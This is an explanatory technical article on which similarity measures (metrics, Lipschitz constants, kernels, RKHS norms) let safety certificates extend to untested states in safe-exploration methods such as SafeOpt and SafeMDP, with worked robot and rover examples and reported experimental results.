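# Which notions of similarity make safety guarantees transfer between situations

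## What does it take for a safety guarantee to carry over from one state to another?

A safety guarantee for a machine is a statement, backed by a proof or by tests, that the machine will not do a certain kind of harm in certain situations. Engineers can test only so many situations, and a proof covers only those that fit its assumptions, so the machine will encounter situations that neither covers. For these, engineers usually rely on similarity. They reason that the machine should be safe in a situation close to one in which it was safe before. This inference can fail badly, and whether it holds depends largely on what "close" means.

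Several kinds of methods rely on carrying a safety guarantee over from one state to another. *Safe exploration* is learning by trying new states or actions without ever entering an unsafe state. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to a violation. A *reachable set* contains all the states a system can reach from given starting states within a given time. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from an observation such as a camera image. Some recent methods measure closeness between embeddings because no better description of the situation is available.

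### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a ledge. Its *state* is a full description of its situation at one moment. In this example, the state consists of the distance x to the edge, in metres, and the speed v towards the edge, in metres per second. We call the robot safe if it would take at least half a second to reach the edge at its present speed. This means x ≥ v/2, or equivalently 2x − v ≥ 0.

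The expression h(s) = 2x − v is then a *safety function*. It gives each state s a number that is at least 0 when the state is safe and larger when there is more margin. When the robot is one metre from the edge and moving at one metre per second, h is 1. At the same distance and three metres per second, h is −1, so the state is unsafe.

We need a distance d(s, s') to say which states are near each other. A *metric* is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical states, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route. A *pseudometric* may also be zero between different states. Distance along the floor is a metric on the robot's positions but only a pseudometric on its full states, because two states with the same position and different speeds are zero metres apart.

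The last ingredient is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that h can change per unit of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines it as the smallest upper bound on the ratio |h(s) − h(s')| / d(s, s') over all pairs of states. The paper writes the chosen metrics as subscripts on the constant, which is useful because the constant depends on the choice of distance. With speed fixed at one metre per second, the robot's h changes by 2 for every metre, so L is 2 per metre.

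If speed can vary, no Lipschitz constant L exists under floor distance. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) point out in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* that a Lipschitz function must take equal values at any two points whose distance is zero. The slow robot and the fast one are at distance zero from each other, but their values are 1 and −1.

### The basic step

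From the definition of L, the values of h at two states differ by at most L·d(s, s'). In the worst case the whole difference is downwards, which gives

h(s') ≥ h(s) − L·d(s, s').

If the right-hand side is at least 0, then s' is safe and does not need to be tested. Rearranging this condition shows that every state within distance h(s)/L of s is safe. This distance is called the *certified radius*.

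For the robot with h = 1 and L = 2 per metre, the certified radius is 0.5 m. It could not be any larger, because h reaches 0 half a metre closer to the edge. Suppose that a strip of wet floor lies ahead and h really falls by up to 5 per metre. Half a metre on, h may be as low as 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. The certificate then covers an unsafe state because L was wrong, and finding a trustworthy L is hard. The inequality also applies only to a single moment, and two robots that are close together now may be far apart a second later.

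Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, use the same radius for states that are strings of bits, for example when choosing which drugs to combine without exceeding a toxicity limit. The distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The certified region is the union of the balls of this radius around a limited number of the most recently tested strings. A string is included only if its safety value is at least the estimated L, so every ball contains at least the strings one bit away.

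The same reasoning can cover a continuous stretch of states with a finite number of checks. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) applies it to planned paths. If consecutive checkpoints are at most ℓ apart, every point on the segment between them is within ℓ/2 of one of them, so a margin of L·ℓ/2 at every checkpoint makes the whole path safe. With L = 2 per metre and checkpoints every 10 cm, the required margin is 0.1. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same reasoning in a proof that a region is unsafe. The samples are spaced so that every state in the region is within ε of one of them. If h is below −L·ε at every sample, h is negative throughout the region, so the whole region counts as unsafe.

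No argument can guarantee a larger radius from the tests and L alone. With several tested states a, the best lower bound on h at a new state s is the largest value of h(a) − L·d(s, a). Sanjuan and colleagues recall the classical McShane–Whitney extension theorem, which shows that this bound, as a function of s, agrees with every test and has Lipschitz constant at most L. This bound could therefore be the true safety function. Guaranteeing a larger radius requires more tests, a smaller L or further knowledge about h.

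The theorem also has an upper bound, the smallest of the values h(a) + L·d(s, a) over the tested states a. The two bounds differ by at most 2L times the distance to the nearest tested state. Only the lower bound is useful for safety, but *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (Yang, Ni and Wang, 2019) uses the upper bound, applied to expected reward, to steer a learning agent towards places it has not tried.

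Yang, Ni and Wang also remark that a pseudometric is enough for their analysis, and it is enough here too. The basic step uses only the bound on how much h can change, and none of the properties of a metric. The triangle inequality matters when we chain steps. Going from s to s' and on to s'' without a new test certifies no more than going straight from s to s'', since the two distances add up to at least the direct one. A new test at s' can certify more. If the robot backs away by half a metre, the bound guarantees only h ≥ 0 there, but if a measurement there gives h = 2, the certified radius around the new spot is one metre.

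### Why choosing a metric is a claim about the world

The basic step depends on L and d only through their product. If the floor is measured in centimetres instead of metres, every distance becomes 100 times larger and L falls to 0.02 per centimetre, so the certified radius is still half a metre. Doubling all distances and halving L also leaves the radius unchanged in real terms. Sanjuan and colleagues use a distance that gives each coordinate a weight, and they make the weights sum to 1 to rule out this rescaling.

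One can also rescale h instead of d. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, observe that dividing a classifier's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with L = 1 and the same decision boundary and robustness. A small L by itself is therefore not evidence of safety.

The size of one kind of difference relative to another does not cancel. The table compares four measures of distance for a robot one metre from the edge and moving at one metre per second, where h = 1. Δx and Δv are the sizes of the differences in position and speed.

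| Distance d | Smallest valid L | Certified change in position alone | Certified change in speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx + Δv | 2 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 2Δx + Δv | 1 | 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
| Δx + 0.01Δv | 100 | 0.01 m | 1 m/s |
| Δx | none | nothing | nothing |

The three distances that have a valid L are all sound. The one that fits the robot best, 2Δx + Δv, gives a metre of position the same weight as two metres per second of speed, which matches their effect on this h. The one that almost ignores speed needs an L of 100 to compensate, which shrinks the certified change in position to a centimetre. Leaving speed out makes the guarantee impossible. An engineer who chooses a distance is in effect claiming which differences between situations matter for safety, and by how much.

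People often make that assertion by default. The distance in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) divides each component of the state by its typical magnitude, which makes sense when the components have different units. But a component's typical magnitude doesn't show how much it matters for safety. For a drone that usually flies at a hundred metres, one metre of height counts as a hundredth of a unit, even when the drone is a metre above the ground.

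### Two extreme distances

A distance d supports the basic step when L·d(s, s') is at least |h(s) − h(s')| for every pair of states. Two extreme choices of d meet this condition, but neither is useful.

One can set the distance between any two different states to 1. If h is bounded, the smallest valid L is then the difference between the highest and lowest values of h. Subtracting this L from h at any tested state gives at most the lowest value of h, which is negative if any state is unsafe. So this distance never certifies an unsafe state or an untested one.

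Uchida and colleagues found that a search over bit strings can get stuck in practice. Two different strings are at least one bit apart, so when the estimate of L is larger than the safety value at every tested string, the ball around each one contains no other string. They therefore cap the estimate at the largest safety value seen recently, which guarantees that at least one string's ball includes its neighbours. This lets the search continue, but they chose the cap for that purpose, and it adds no evidence about how fast safety changes.

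The other extreme is the pseudometric d(s, s') = |h(s) − h(s')|. It is the smallest distance for which h satisfies the condition above with L = 1, because that condition requires d(s, s') to be at least |h(s) − h(s')|. It ignores every difference that is irrelevant to safety, so a guarantee can carry over from a robot in one building to a robot in another. But computing the distance to a new state requires h at that state, and once h is known there, the distance is unnecessary.

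A useful distance d must be computable from what the system can observe before anyone knows whether the new state is safe, and it must still be large enough wherever h differs between states. Making d too small anywhere, for the L in use, is worse than making it too large, because the certificate can then be false rather than just covering less than it could.

### Why a safe/unsafe label is not enough

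So far, h has been a graded number, but often the only record is a label marking each state safe or unsafe. If the engineers use that label as the safety function, with h = 1 for safe and h = −1 for unsafe, no finite L works. On a straight line from a safe spot to an unsafe one, with the label checked every centimetre, two neighbouring checks must disagree somewhere. There h changes by 2 within a centimetre, so L is at least 200 per metre. Checking every millimetre raises that bound to 2,000 per metre, and it keeps growing without limit as the spacing shrinks.

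On a *connected* space, one that does not fall into two separate pieces, a function that takes only two values and has a Lipschitz constant must take the same value everywhere, so either every state is safe or none is. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same argument for a classifier that divides space in two with a flat boundary, where the classifier's slope is infinite. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) conclude in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that without prior knowledge about the safety function, which might be discontinuous, nobody can ensure that a learning agent visits only safe states.

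One solution is to use a graded safety margin. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a Mars rover that can climb slopes of up to 30°, on terrain with a steep hill and a crater it could not leave. Their safety function uses the difference in height between one square metre and the next, rather than labelling each square safe or unsafe. This difference shrinks gradually as the ground levels out, and they set the limit at a cautious 25°.

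A more general choice is the signed distance to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, positive on the safe side and negative on the other. It always has L = 1, and its certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues show that none of the most accurate classifiers with L = 1 gives better certificates. They add that nobody can construct it explicitly, because that requires knowing the true boundary. Using |h(s) − h(s')| is circular in the same way.

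Graded margins are also harder to collect. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that picks up an open bag. A person can tell from a camera image whether the contents have spilled, but it is much harder to put a number on how close the bag is to spilling. A network trained on the spilled/not-spilled labels does produce graded output, but its Lipschitz constant L is very large because the output nearly jumps at the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues lower L by adding a training penalty on steep slopes, which smooths the output without new labels. The basic step also needs the output to track how near the bag is to spilling, and a lower L does not by itself show that it still does.

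The other solution is a gap, where every safe state is at least 2r away from every unsafe one and there are no states in between. We can then define a function as the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe state, divided by 2r. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that a function built this way has L = 1/r and is at least 1 on safe states and at most −1 on unsafe ones, so its certified radius is at least r. They looked for such gaps between differently labelled pictures in four image collections, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart. In SVHN, a set of house numbers, the figure was 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy examples were removed.

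Those are gaps between the images someone collected, and other images could lie in between. Bit strings have a real gap, since nothing lies between two neighbouring strings, but it is too narrow to help. With labels of 1 and −1, L can be as high as 2 per bit, which gives a certified radius of half a bit. The robot has no gap, because it can stop at any distance from the ledge. Its engineers need a margin they can measure, since a label will not extend a guarantee by even one millimetre.

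## How do safe-exploration algorithms use distance to enter untested states?

An agent can extend its certified region by moving to its edge, measuring h there and computing a new certified radius. Safe-exploration algorithms repeat this step. Many build on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

### Moving outwards along a line

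Suppose a rover can stand anywhere on a straight line, d is the ordinary distance in metres, and L is 2 per metre. The rover starts at position 0, which is safe. The ground becomes unsafe just past position 1, but nobody knows this yet. At each stop the rover measures h, divides it by L to get the distance certified as safe, and drives that far.

| Position | Measured h | Certified up to | Certified up to, with all distances halved by mistake |
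|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With correct distances, the third measurement certifies the line up to the true boundary. At the boundary, h is 0, so the certified radius is also 0 and the rover stops.

The last column shows the result if the software records every distance as half its true value but keeps L = 2 instead of raising it to the correct value, 4. From the second measurement, the software now certifies positions up to 1.3, where h is −0.6 if it keeps falling by 2 per metre. The first two measurements don't reveal the mistake, because h changed by only 0.2 between them over a recorded distance of 0.25, and L = 2 allows a change of 0.5.

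### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt searches a finite set of options, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, for the best one without trying any that fall below a safety threshold. A single function measures both how good and how safe an option is, and h is that function minus the threshold. The options correspond to states, except that the algorithm can try any of them at any time.

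1. **Start from a seed set.** The user supplies at least one option that is safe. Without one, the first trial would be a gamble.
2. **Bound h from noisy measurements.** SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a standard deviation for h at every option. The mean plus or minus √β standard deviations is an interval that should contain the true h. We can call its lower end l(s) and its upper end u(s). SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all the intervals so far, so l(s) never falls.
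3. **Expand the safe set.** A new option s' joins the set if some option s already in it satisfies l(s) − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0. This is the basic step with the lower bound in place of h.
4. **Choose the next trial.** SafeOpt considers the safe options that might turn out to be the best, and also the *expanders*. An expander is a safe option for which u(s) − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0 for some s' outside the set, so a favourable measurement there could enlarge the set. SafeOpt tries whichever of all these has the widest interval, and then returns to step 2.

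The optimistic bound u only influences which safe option SafeOpt tries next. If u is too high, the algorithm wastes a trial. SafeOpt uses the pessimistic bound l to decide which options to admit to the safe set, so an error in l can do harm.

Noise makes the set smaller. If h on the rover's line can only be known to within 0.1, the first measurement certifies positions up to 0.45 instead of 0.5. Exploration then ends at 0.95, where h is 0.1 and its lower bound is 0.

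Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option SafeOpt tries is safe. With the same probability, it finds in finite time an option within ε of the best one it could reach safely. The user chooses δ and ε. The proof assumes that L is correct, the seed options are safe, the noise is bounded and averages zero, and h is smooth by the standard of the Gaussian process.

In their simulations these assumptions held almost by construction, because they drew 100 random functions from the same Gaussian process that SafeOpt used and estimated L from the slopes of such functions. SafeOpt rarely sampled below the threshold, while a standard optimiser with no safety rule regularly did. A simpler safe method, which always tried the certified option with the highest upper bound, sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre options at the edge of the safe set. Only measuring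 those options could enlarge the set.

### The kernel as a notion of similarity

A Gaussian process needs a *kernel*, a function k(s, s') that specifies how strongly the values of h at two states should vary together. A common choice is k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the ordinary distance between the states and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel is 0.61 at r = ℓ and 0.01 at r = 3ℓ. A measurement therefore provides a lot of information about states within one length scale and almost none about states three length scales away.

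The kernel can use measures of similarity other than physical distance. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt by having it recommend films while trying to avoid any that the user would rate below average. They described each film by 20 numbers computed from other people's ratings, so films with similar rating patterns counted as similar. For one user, they started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above average. The optimiser without a safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, which the user had rated below average. Across all users, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

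A kernel also defines a distance. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, use

d(s, s') = √(k(s, s) − 2k(s, s') + k(s', s')).

Every kernel defines a *norm*, a number that measures how large and wiggly a function is relative to that kernel. If the norm of h is at most L, then L is a Lipschitz constant for h under this distance.

For the kernel above, the distance is √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²)). This is almost exactly r/ℓ for nearby states but levels off at about 1.41 for states far apart. The bound on the norm also keeps h at or below L, so the certified radius h/L is at most 1 in kernel distance, or about 1.18ℓ in ordinary distance. No single measurement can certify a state further away than that this way, however safe the measured state is. Choosing ℓ, like choosing a metric, therefore means making an assumption about how far evidence of safety extends.

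An algorithm can do without the Lipschitz constant L because the kernel already contains a notion of similarity. Sui and colleagues mention a version of SafeOpt that admits an option whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound for that option is at least 0, and they note that in practice this test can replace the Lipschitz test entirely. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* takes this approach and criticizes the usual methods for adding a critical extra parameter. Dropping L removes one number that could be wrong, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the kernel, which can also be wrong.

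### Safe, reachable and returnable

A real rover has to drive to each new place, and it has to be able to leave again. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, extends SafeOpt to this setting. It enters a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

- **Safe:** the state passes SafeOpt's test, l(s) − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0 for some s in the current set.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads there from the current set.
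- **Returnable:** some sequence of actions leads back to the current set, and every state on the way passes the safety test.

Distance helps only with the first condition. The other two depend on which state each action leads to, and SafeMDP must be given this information in advance. In the Mars simulation, a spot just inside the crater may be one metre from safe ground and shallow enough for the rover to drive down to. The rover still must not go there, because it could not climb back out.

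The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions with known, deterministic outcomes. As in SafeOpt, L must be correct, h must have a bounded norm, and the noise must be bounded with mean zero. The starting set must be safe, and the rover must be able to drive between any two states in that set without leaving it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the rover's route is safe, and after finitely many measurements the explored set contains every state that an algorithm could safely reach while knowing h to within ε. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε².

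In a simulation, a rover using SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in a 120 by 70 metre area, taking 525 measurements and never attempting an unsafe move. The rover soon got stuck when Turchetta and colleagues removed the return condition, and it drove over the edge of a crater when they removed the safety condition. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

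This is good evidence for the three conditions but weak evidence for the Lipschitz test. In the experiment, the algorithm used the Gaussian process's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and used L only to pick expanders. The intervals were also far narrower than the theorem requires. The theorem sets β to 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm of h, t counts the measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements can give about h. For t = 525 and δ = 5%, the second term alone is about 238,000 times γ. The experiment used β = 2, a value meant to give safety at each step rather than over the whole run.

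For some systems, the three conditions rule out full exploration. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) describes a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise. It must swing close to an obstacle to detect it, and by then it can no longer avoid a collision. The paper's guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems and covers those that can be steered locally in any direction, such as cars and drones.

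### Similarity between actions instead of places

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, base their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, on similarity between the effects of actions. For example, a tightrope walker who wants to cross between two towers can practise on a rope a few feet above the ground, because a step has the same effect on both ropes, even though the ropes may be far apart and a fall from the high one is much worse.

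The algorithm compares *state-action pairs*, each an action taken in a particular state. It is given the pairs that cause immediate harm, but not where actions lead. An action that causes no immediate harm may still lead to a state where every option is harmful. The algorithm therefore uses similarity to transfer information about where actions lead from one pair to another, without using a safety function h or constant L.

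The user supplies this similarity in two parts. The first is an analogy α, which matches each possible next state of one pair with a next state of the other. The second is a number Δ for every two pairs, between 0 and 2. Let T(s, a, s') be the probability that action a in state s leads to s'. The supplied Δ must satisfy

Σ |T(s, a, s') − T(s̃, ã, α(s'))| ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over all next states s'. For the two tightropes, α matches each position on the practice rope with the same position on the real one, and Δ is 0.

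The proof also assumes that the agent starts in a safe set where it can move around freely, that it can travel between safe states in a reasonable time, and that every possible outcome has at least a known probability τ. Finally, whenever the agent considers a new action that is in fact safe, there must be a route back whose every step has an analogue in the set the agent already trusts, with Δ at most τ/4. For example, the tightrope walker must be able to rehearse turning round and coming back, as well as crossing.

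The threshold τ/4 makes sense because a guarantee must cover every possible outcome. If an outcome never happens on the practice rope, its counterpart on the real rope has a probability of at most τ/4. Every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, so the counterpart can't happen either. The gap between τ/4 and τ allows for errors in estimating probabilities from a finite number of trials.

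Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action in a run of any length. It also does noticeably worse than the best safe strategy on only a limited number of steps.

Roderick and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small simulated worlds. One was a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, which the agent could jump over. There, pairs were analogous if the actions were the same and the states were near each other. The other was a platform game in which horizontal position didn't matter, but the surface (sand, ice or concrete) had to match. Their algorithm never reached an unsafe state in either world. Three standard learning algorithms, which also had access to the analogies but no safety rule, reached unsafe states many times:

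| Algorithm | Unsafe states, islands (average) | Unsafe states, platform game (average) |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to the certified set also reached no unsafe state, but they took many more poor actions before settling on a good strategy. The safety came from the certified set and the analogies used to extend it. Since the experimenters designed both the worlds and the analogies, the results do not show how well an engineer could supply Δ for a real machine.

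### How recent methods use the Lipschitz constant

L is optional in some newer methods, such as the one Prajapat and colleagues developed for vehicles that move continuously. Their method first certifies the states where the Gaussian process's lower bound is at least 0. If L is known, it adds every state that passes the Lipschitz test from some other state. It then takes measurements only in the added strip, because that is where the safe region can still grow. They ran 40 simulations of a wheeled robot, four in each of ten environments. Every version of the method stayed safe and explored the whole reachable region, and the version with L finished soonest. They gave that version the true Lipschitz constant, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

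*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) relies on L much more heavily. Instead of using a Gaussian process, it estimates h at each state by a weighted average of the measurements within some distance λ. The value of h where each measurement was taken may differ from h at the state itself by up to L·λ, so the error bound is L·λ plus a noise term. More measurements shrink only the noise term. The method then expands the safe set in the same way as SafeMDP, including the conditions on reaching and returning. The time to process a measurement stays constant, whereas with a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

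On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, this method explored in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for this method and 674 for the other, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct squares. For L they reused the value 0.08 from an earlier experiment on randomly generated grids. The theorem requires an L that is valid for the terrain being explored, so the lack of violations is encouraging but doesn't follow from the proof.

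Shinde and colleagues developed a method for robots that may skid. Before each action, it checks that every state the robot could end up in is safe and allows a return. They ran 80 trials in eight simulated landscapes, with a robot that moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time. With their method, the robot reached its goal in every trial without violating safety. With an earlier method that doesn't account for skidding, it reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated safety in the other 65%.

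For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues gave up the guarantee of return and replaced the Lipschitz test with the Gaussian process's bounds. In 425 runs, violations fell from 49.8% with the earlier method to 6.82%, and the robot reached its goal in 70.35% of runs, up from 41.8%. A variant that accepts narrower intervals whenever it gets stuck reached the goal in 88.47% of runs, with violations in 9.88%. They attribute the remaining violations mainly to badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

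They also had a robot arm push its way between containers that looked the same but differed in weight and balance. The arm had to avoid tipping any of them too far. They measured similarity using the arm's position relative to the container, so that earlier measurements still applied after the container slid. This distance ignores where on the table the contact happens, which is sound only if the table is equally slippery everywhere. In 55 simulated trials, the more cautious of two settings reached the goal 76.36% of the time with no violations, while the version that ignored randomness had violations in 50.9% of trials. A real arm also got through two arrangements of partly filled Pringles cans without tipping any too far.

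### Why exploration stops at gaps

Suppose the rover's line is unsafe between 1.0 and 1.4 and safe again after that. If L is correct, no certified radius reaches an unsafe position, so a rover confined to the line can never get to the far side by expanding its safe set. On open ground, it may be able to go around the unsafe stretch, provided that a chain of overlapping certified regions leads to the far side.

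A gap between available positions can also stop exploration, even when nothing in the gap is dangerous. Suppose the only available positions, 0 and 0.6, are both safe. The measurement h = 1 at position 0 certifies positions up to 0.5, so the algorithm can't enter 0.6. Repeating the measurement reduces the noise but doesn't increase h. An extra position at 0.5 would let the algorithm reach 0.6 if h there were at least 0.2.

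Sui and colleagues define the limit of exploration as the set reached by repeatedly applying the expansion step to the seed set, as if every state admitted so far had been measured to within ε. They point out that an algorithm that learns h only to within ε cannot certify any state outside this set. This holds for certification by L. A Gaussian process's own bounds can sometimes certify states across a gap, because they rely on stronger assumptions about the shape of h.

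Coarse grids also create gaps between states. Turchetta and colleagues used a Mars map with squares one metre wide, and they had to tune the Gaussian process so that the algorithm would explore while staying safe. They write that more cautious settings would also have worked with a finer grid. Uchida and colleagues' search over bit strings stalled for the same reason. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this problem by working with continuous positions, but an unbroken barrier of unsafe states would still stop their robot.

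The expansion step can't produce the information needed to cross such a barrier. SafeOpt can explore both sides if the user includes a safe option from each in the seed set. A person who knows the far side could also help. In their island world, Roderick and colleagues gave the agent analogies that let it learn where a jump over the dangerous cells would land before it tried one.

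## What happens when the assumed smoothness is wrong?

Setting L too high can stop a safe-exploration algorithm from exploring, while setting it too low can lead it into unsafe states. For the rover at position 0, where h = 1, the correct L of 2 per metre certifies a radius of half a metre. If its engineers assume L = 20, the radius falls to 5 cm, and a rover that can stop only every 10 cm never moves. If they assume L = 1, the radius grows to a full metre, at the edge of which h may be as low as −1. The engineers notice at once when L is too high because the rover stands still, but they may not notice that it is too low until the rover enters an unsafe state. It is therefore dangerous to tune L by lowering it until the rover starts exploring.

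### Why samples give only a lower bound on L

An obvious estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two measurements, the largest value of |h(a) − h(b)| / d(a, b). The true L is at least this large and may be much larger. Suppose the rover has measured h every 10 cm and found exactly 1 each time. The estimate is then 0, which would certify the whole line. But there may be a narrow crack between two measurements, where h drops to −0.5 and recovers within 10 cm, making L at least 1.5/0.05 = 30 per metre. Measuring every centimetre would reveal this crack but could miss one a tenth as wide, for which L is at least 300 per metre.

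Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, also argues that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L of a noisy simulation can't be estimated without sampling every point. The data do support a lower confidence bound, which Keslin proves approaches L as the number of sampled points grows. Lowering the confidence level makes this bound exceed L more often, but the theory gives only a maximum for how often that happens, not a minimum.

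A single steep spot raises the Lipschitz constant L for the whole space. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) replaces L with an average slope. That suits a learner that can tolerate occasional errors, but a low average doesn't rule out a steep spot where a safety guarantee fails.

### Assumptions that give an upper bound

The engineers can bound L from measurements if they assume a limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose it changes by at most M per metre, and measurements along a line are ε apart. Somewhere between two neighbouring measurements, the true slope equals the slope of the straight line joining them. Elsewhere in that gap, it differs from this by at most M·ε. L is therefore at most the steepest slope between neighbouring measurements plus M·ε. With M = 5 and measurements every 10 cm, the engineers add 0.5 per metre. But this requires knowing M, and samples can't establish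 M any more than they can establish L.

Other results rely on sampling the whole space at random. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that n uniform samples give a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant by 3·exp(−nκδ^(2D−1)), where δ is the tolerance, D is the number of dimensions and κ is a constant that depends on D. At δ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the required number of samples by about 100, before any change in κ. The proof requires two samples to land close to the steepest point. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that an estimate from uniform random samples becomes valid after finitely many of them. But a narrower steep region takes more samples to hit, so the user can't tell when there are enough.

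These methods have a more basic problem in safe exploration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the measurements used to estimate L must themselves be safe. The rover can't collect them by sampling uniformly, because that would send it into the crater.

L therefore has to come from somewhere else. *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) estimates it from earlier related tasks and adds a margin against underestimation. This helps only if the new task isn't much steeper than the earlier ones. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. For the robot near the ledge, the rule that it must stay half a second from the edge gives L = 2 per metre at a fixed speed.

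### The norm behind Gaussian-process guarantees

The guarantees for Gaussian processes also need an upper bound on the *RKHS norm* of h, which measures how large and wiggly h is relative to the kernel. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions with a finite norm under a given kernel. If h is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, h(s) = Σ αᵢ k(s, sᵢ), its squared norm is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ).

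The norm of h is hard to judge from a graph. For example, with the kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²), the bump h(x) = exp(−x²/2w²) has norm 1 when it is as wide as the kernel (w = ℓ). The norm is 1.26 at w = 0.75ℓ, 2.36 at w = 0.71ℓ and infinite at w = 0.70ℓ, although the last two bumps look almost identical.

The norm determines how wide the Gaussian process's intervals must be. In the bound that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, the interval reaches β standard deviations either side of the mean, where

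β = B + a noise term computed from the data,

and B is an upper bound on the norm. A function with norm 10 therefore needs intervals of more than 10 standard deviations on each side.

As with L, data alone give only a lower bound on the norm of h. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain why in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. Many functions pass through a given set of exact measurements. The norm of h is at least as large as the smallest norm among these functions, but it could be any amount larger.

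Engineering knowledge doesn't provide an upper bound either. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm, including one that adds up the frequencies in h and gives high frequencies more weight. They know of no realistic case in which someone has used these formulas to turn practical knowledge into a number for B. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how high is enough.

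Newer methods still assume that B is known, including those in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025). The second paper uses the norm both to set the width of the intervals and as the Lipschitz constant under the kernel's own distance, so an underestimate makes the intervals too narrow and the certified radius too large.

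### How often guessed bounds fail

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of replaced the proven β with a guess that the safety proof doesn't cover, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The commonly used proven bounds were often so wide that the algorithm could not explore.

They first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the function left its interval somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

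They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of every search space was unsafe. They compared SafeOpt at β = 2 with two algorithms of their own, Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes β from the proven formula, and LoSBO, which does not use the norm for safety. Performance in the table is h at the option the algorithm finally selected as best, as a share of the highest h available.

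| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
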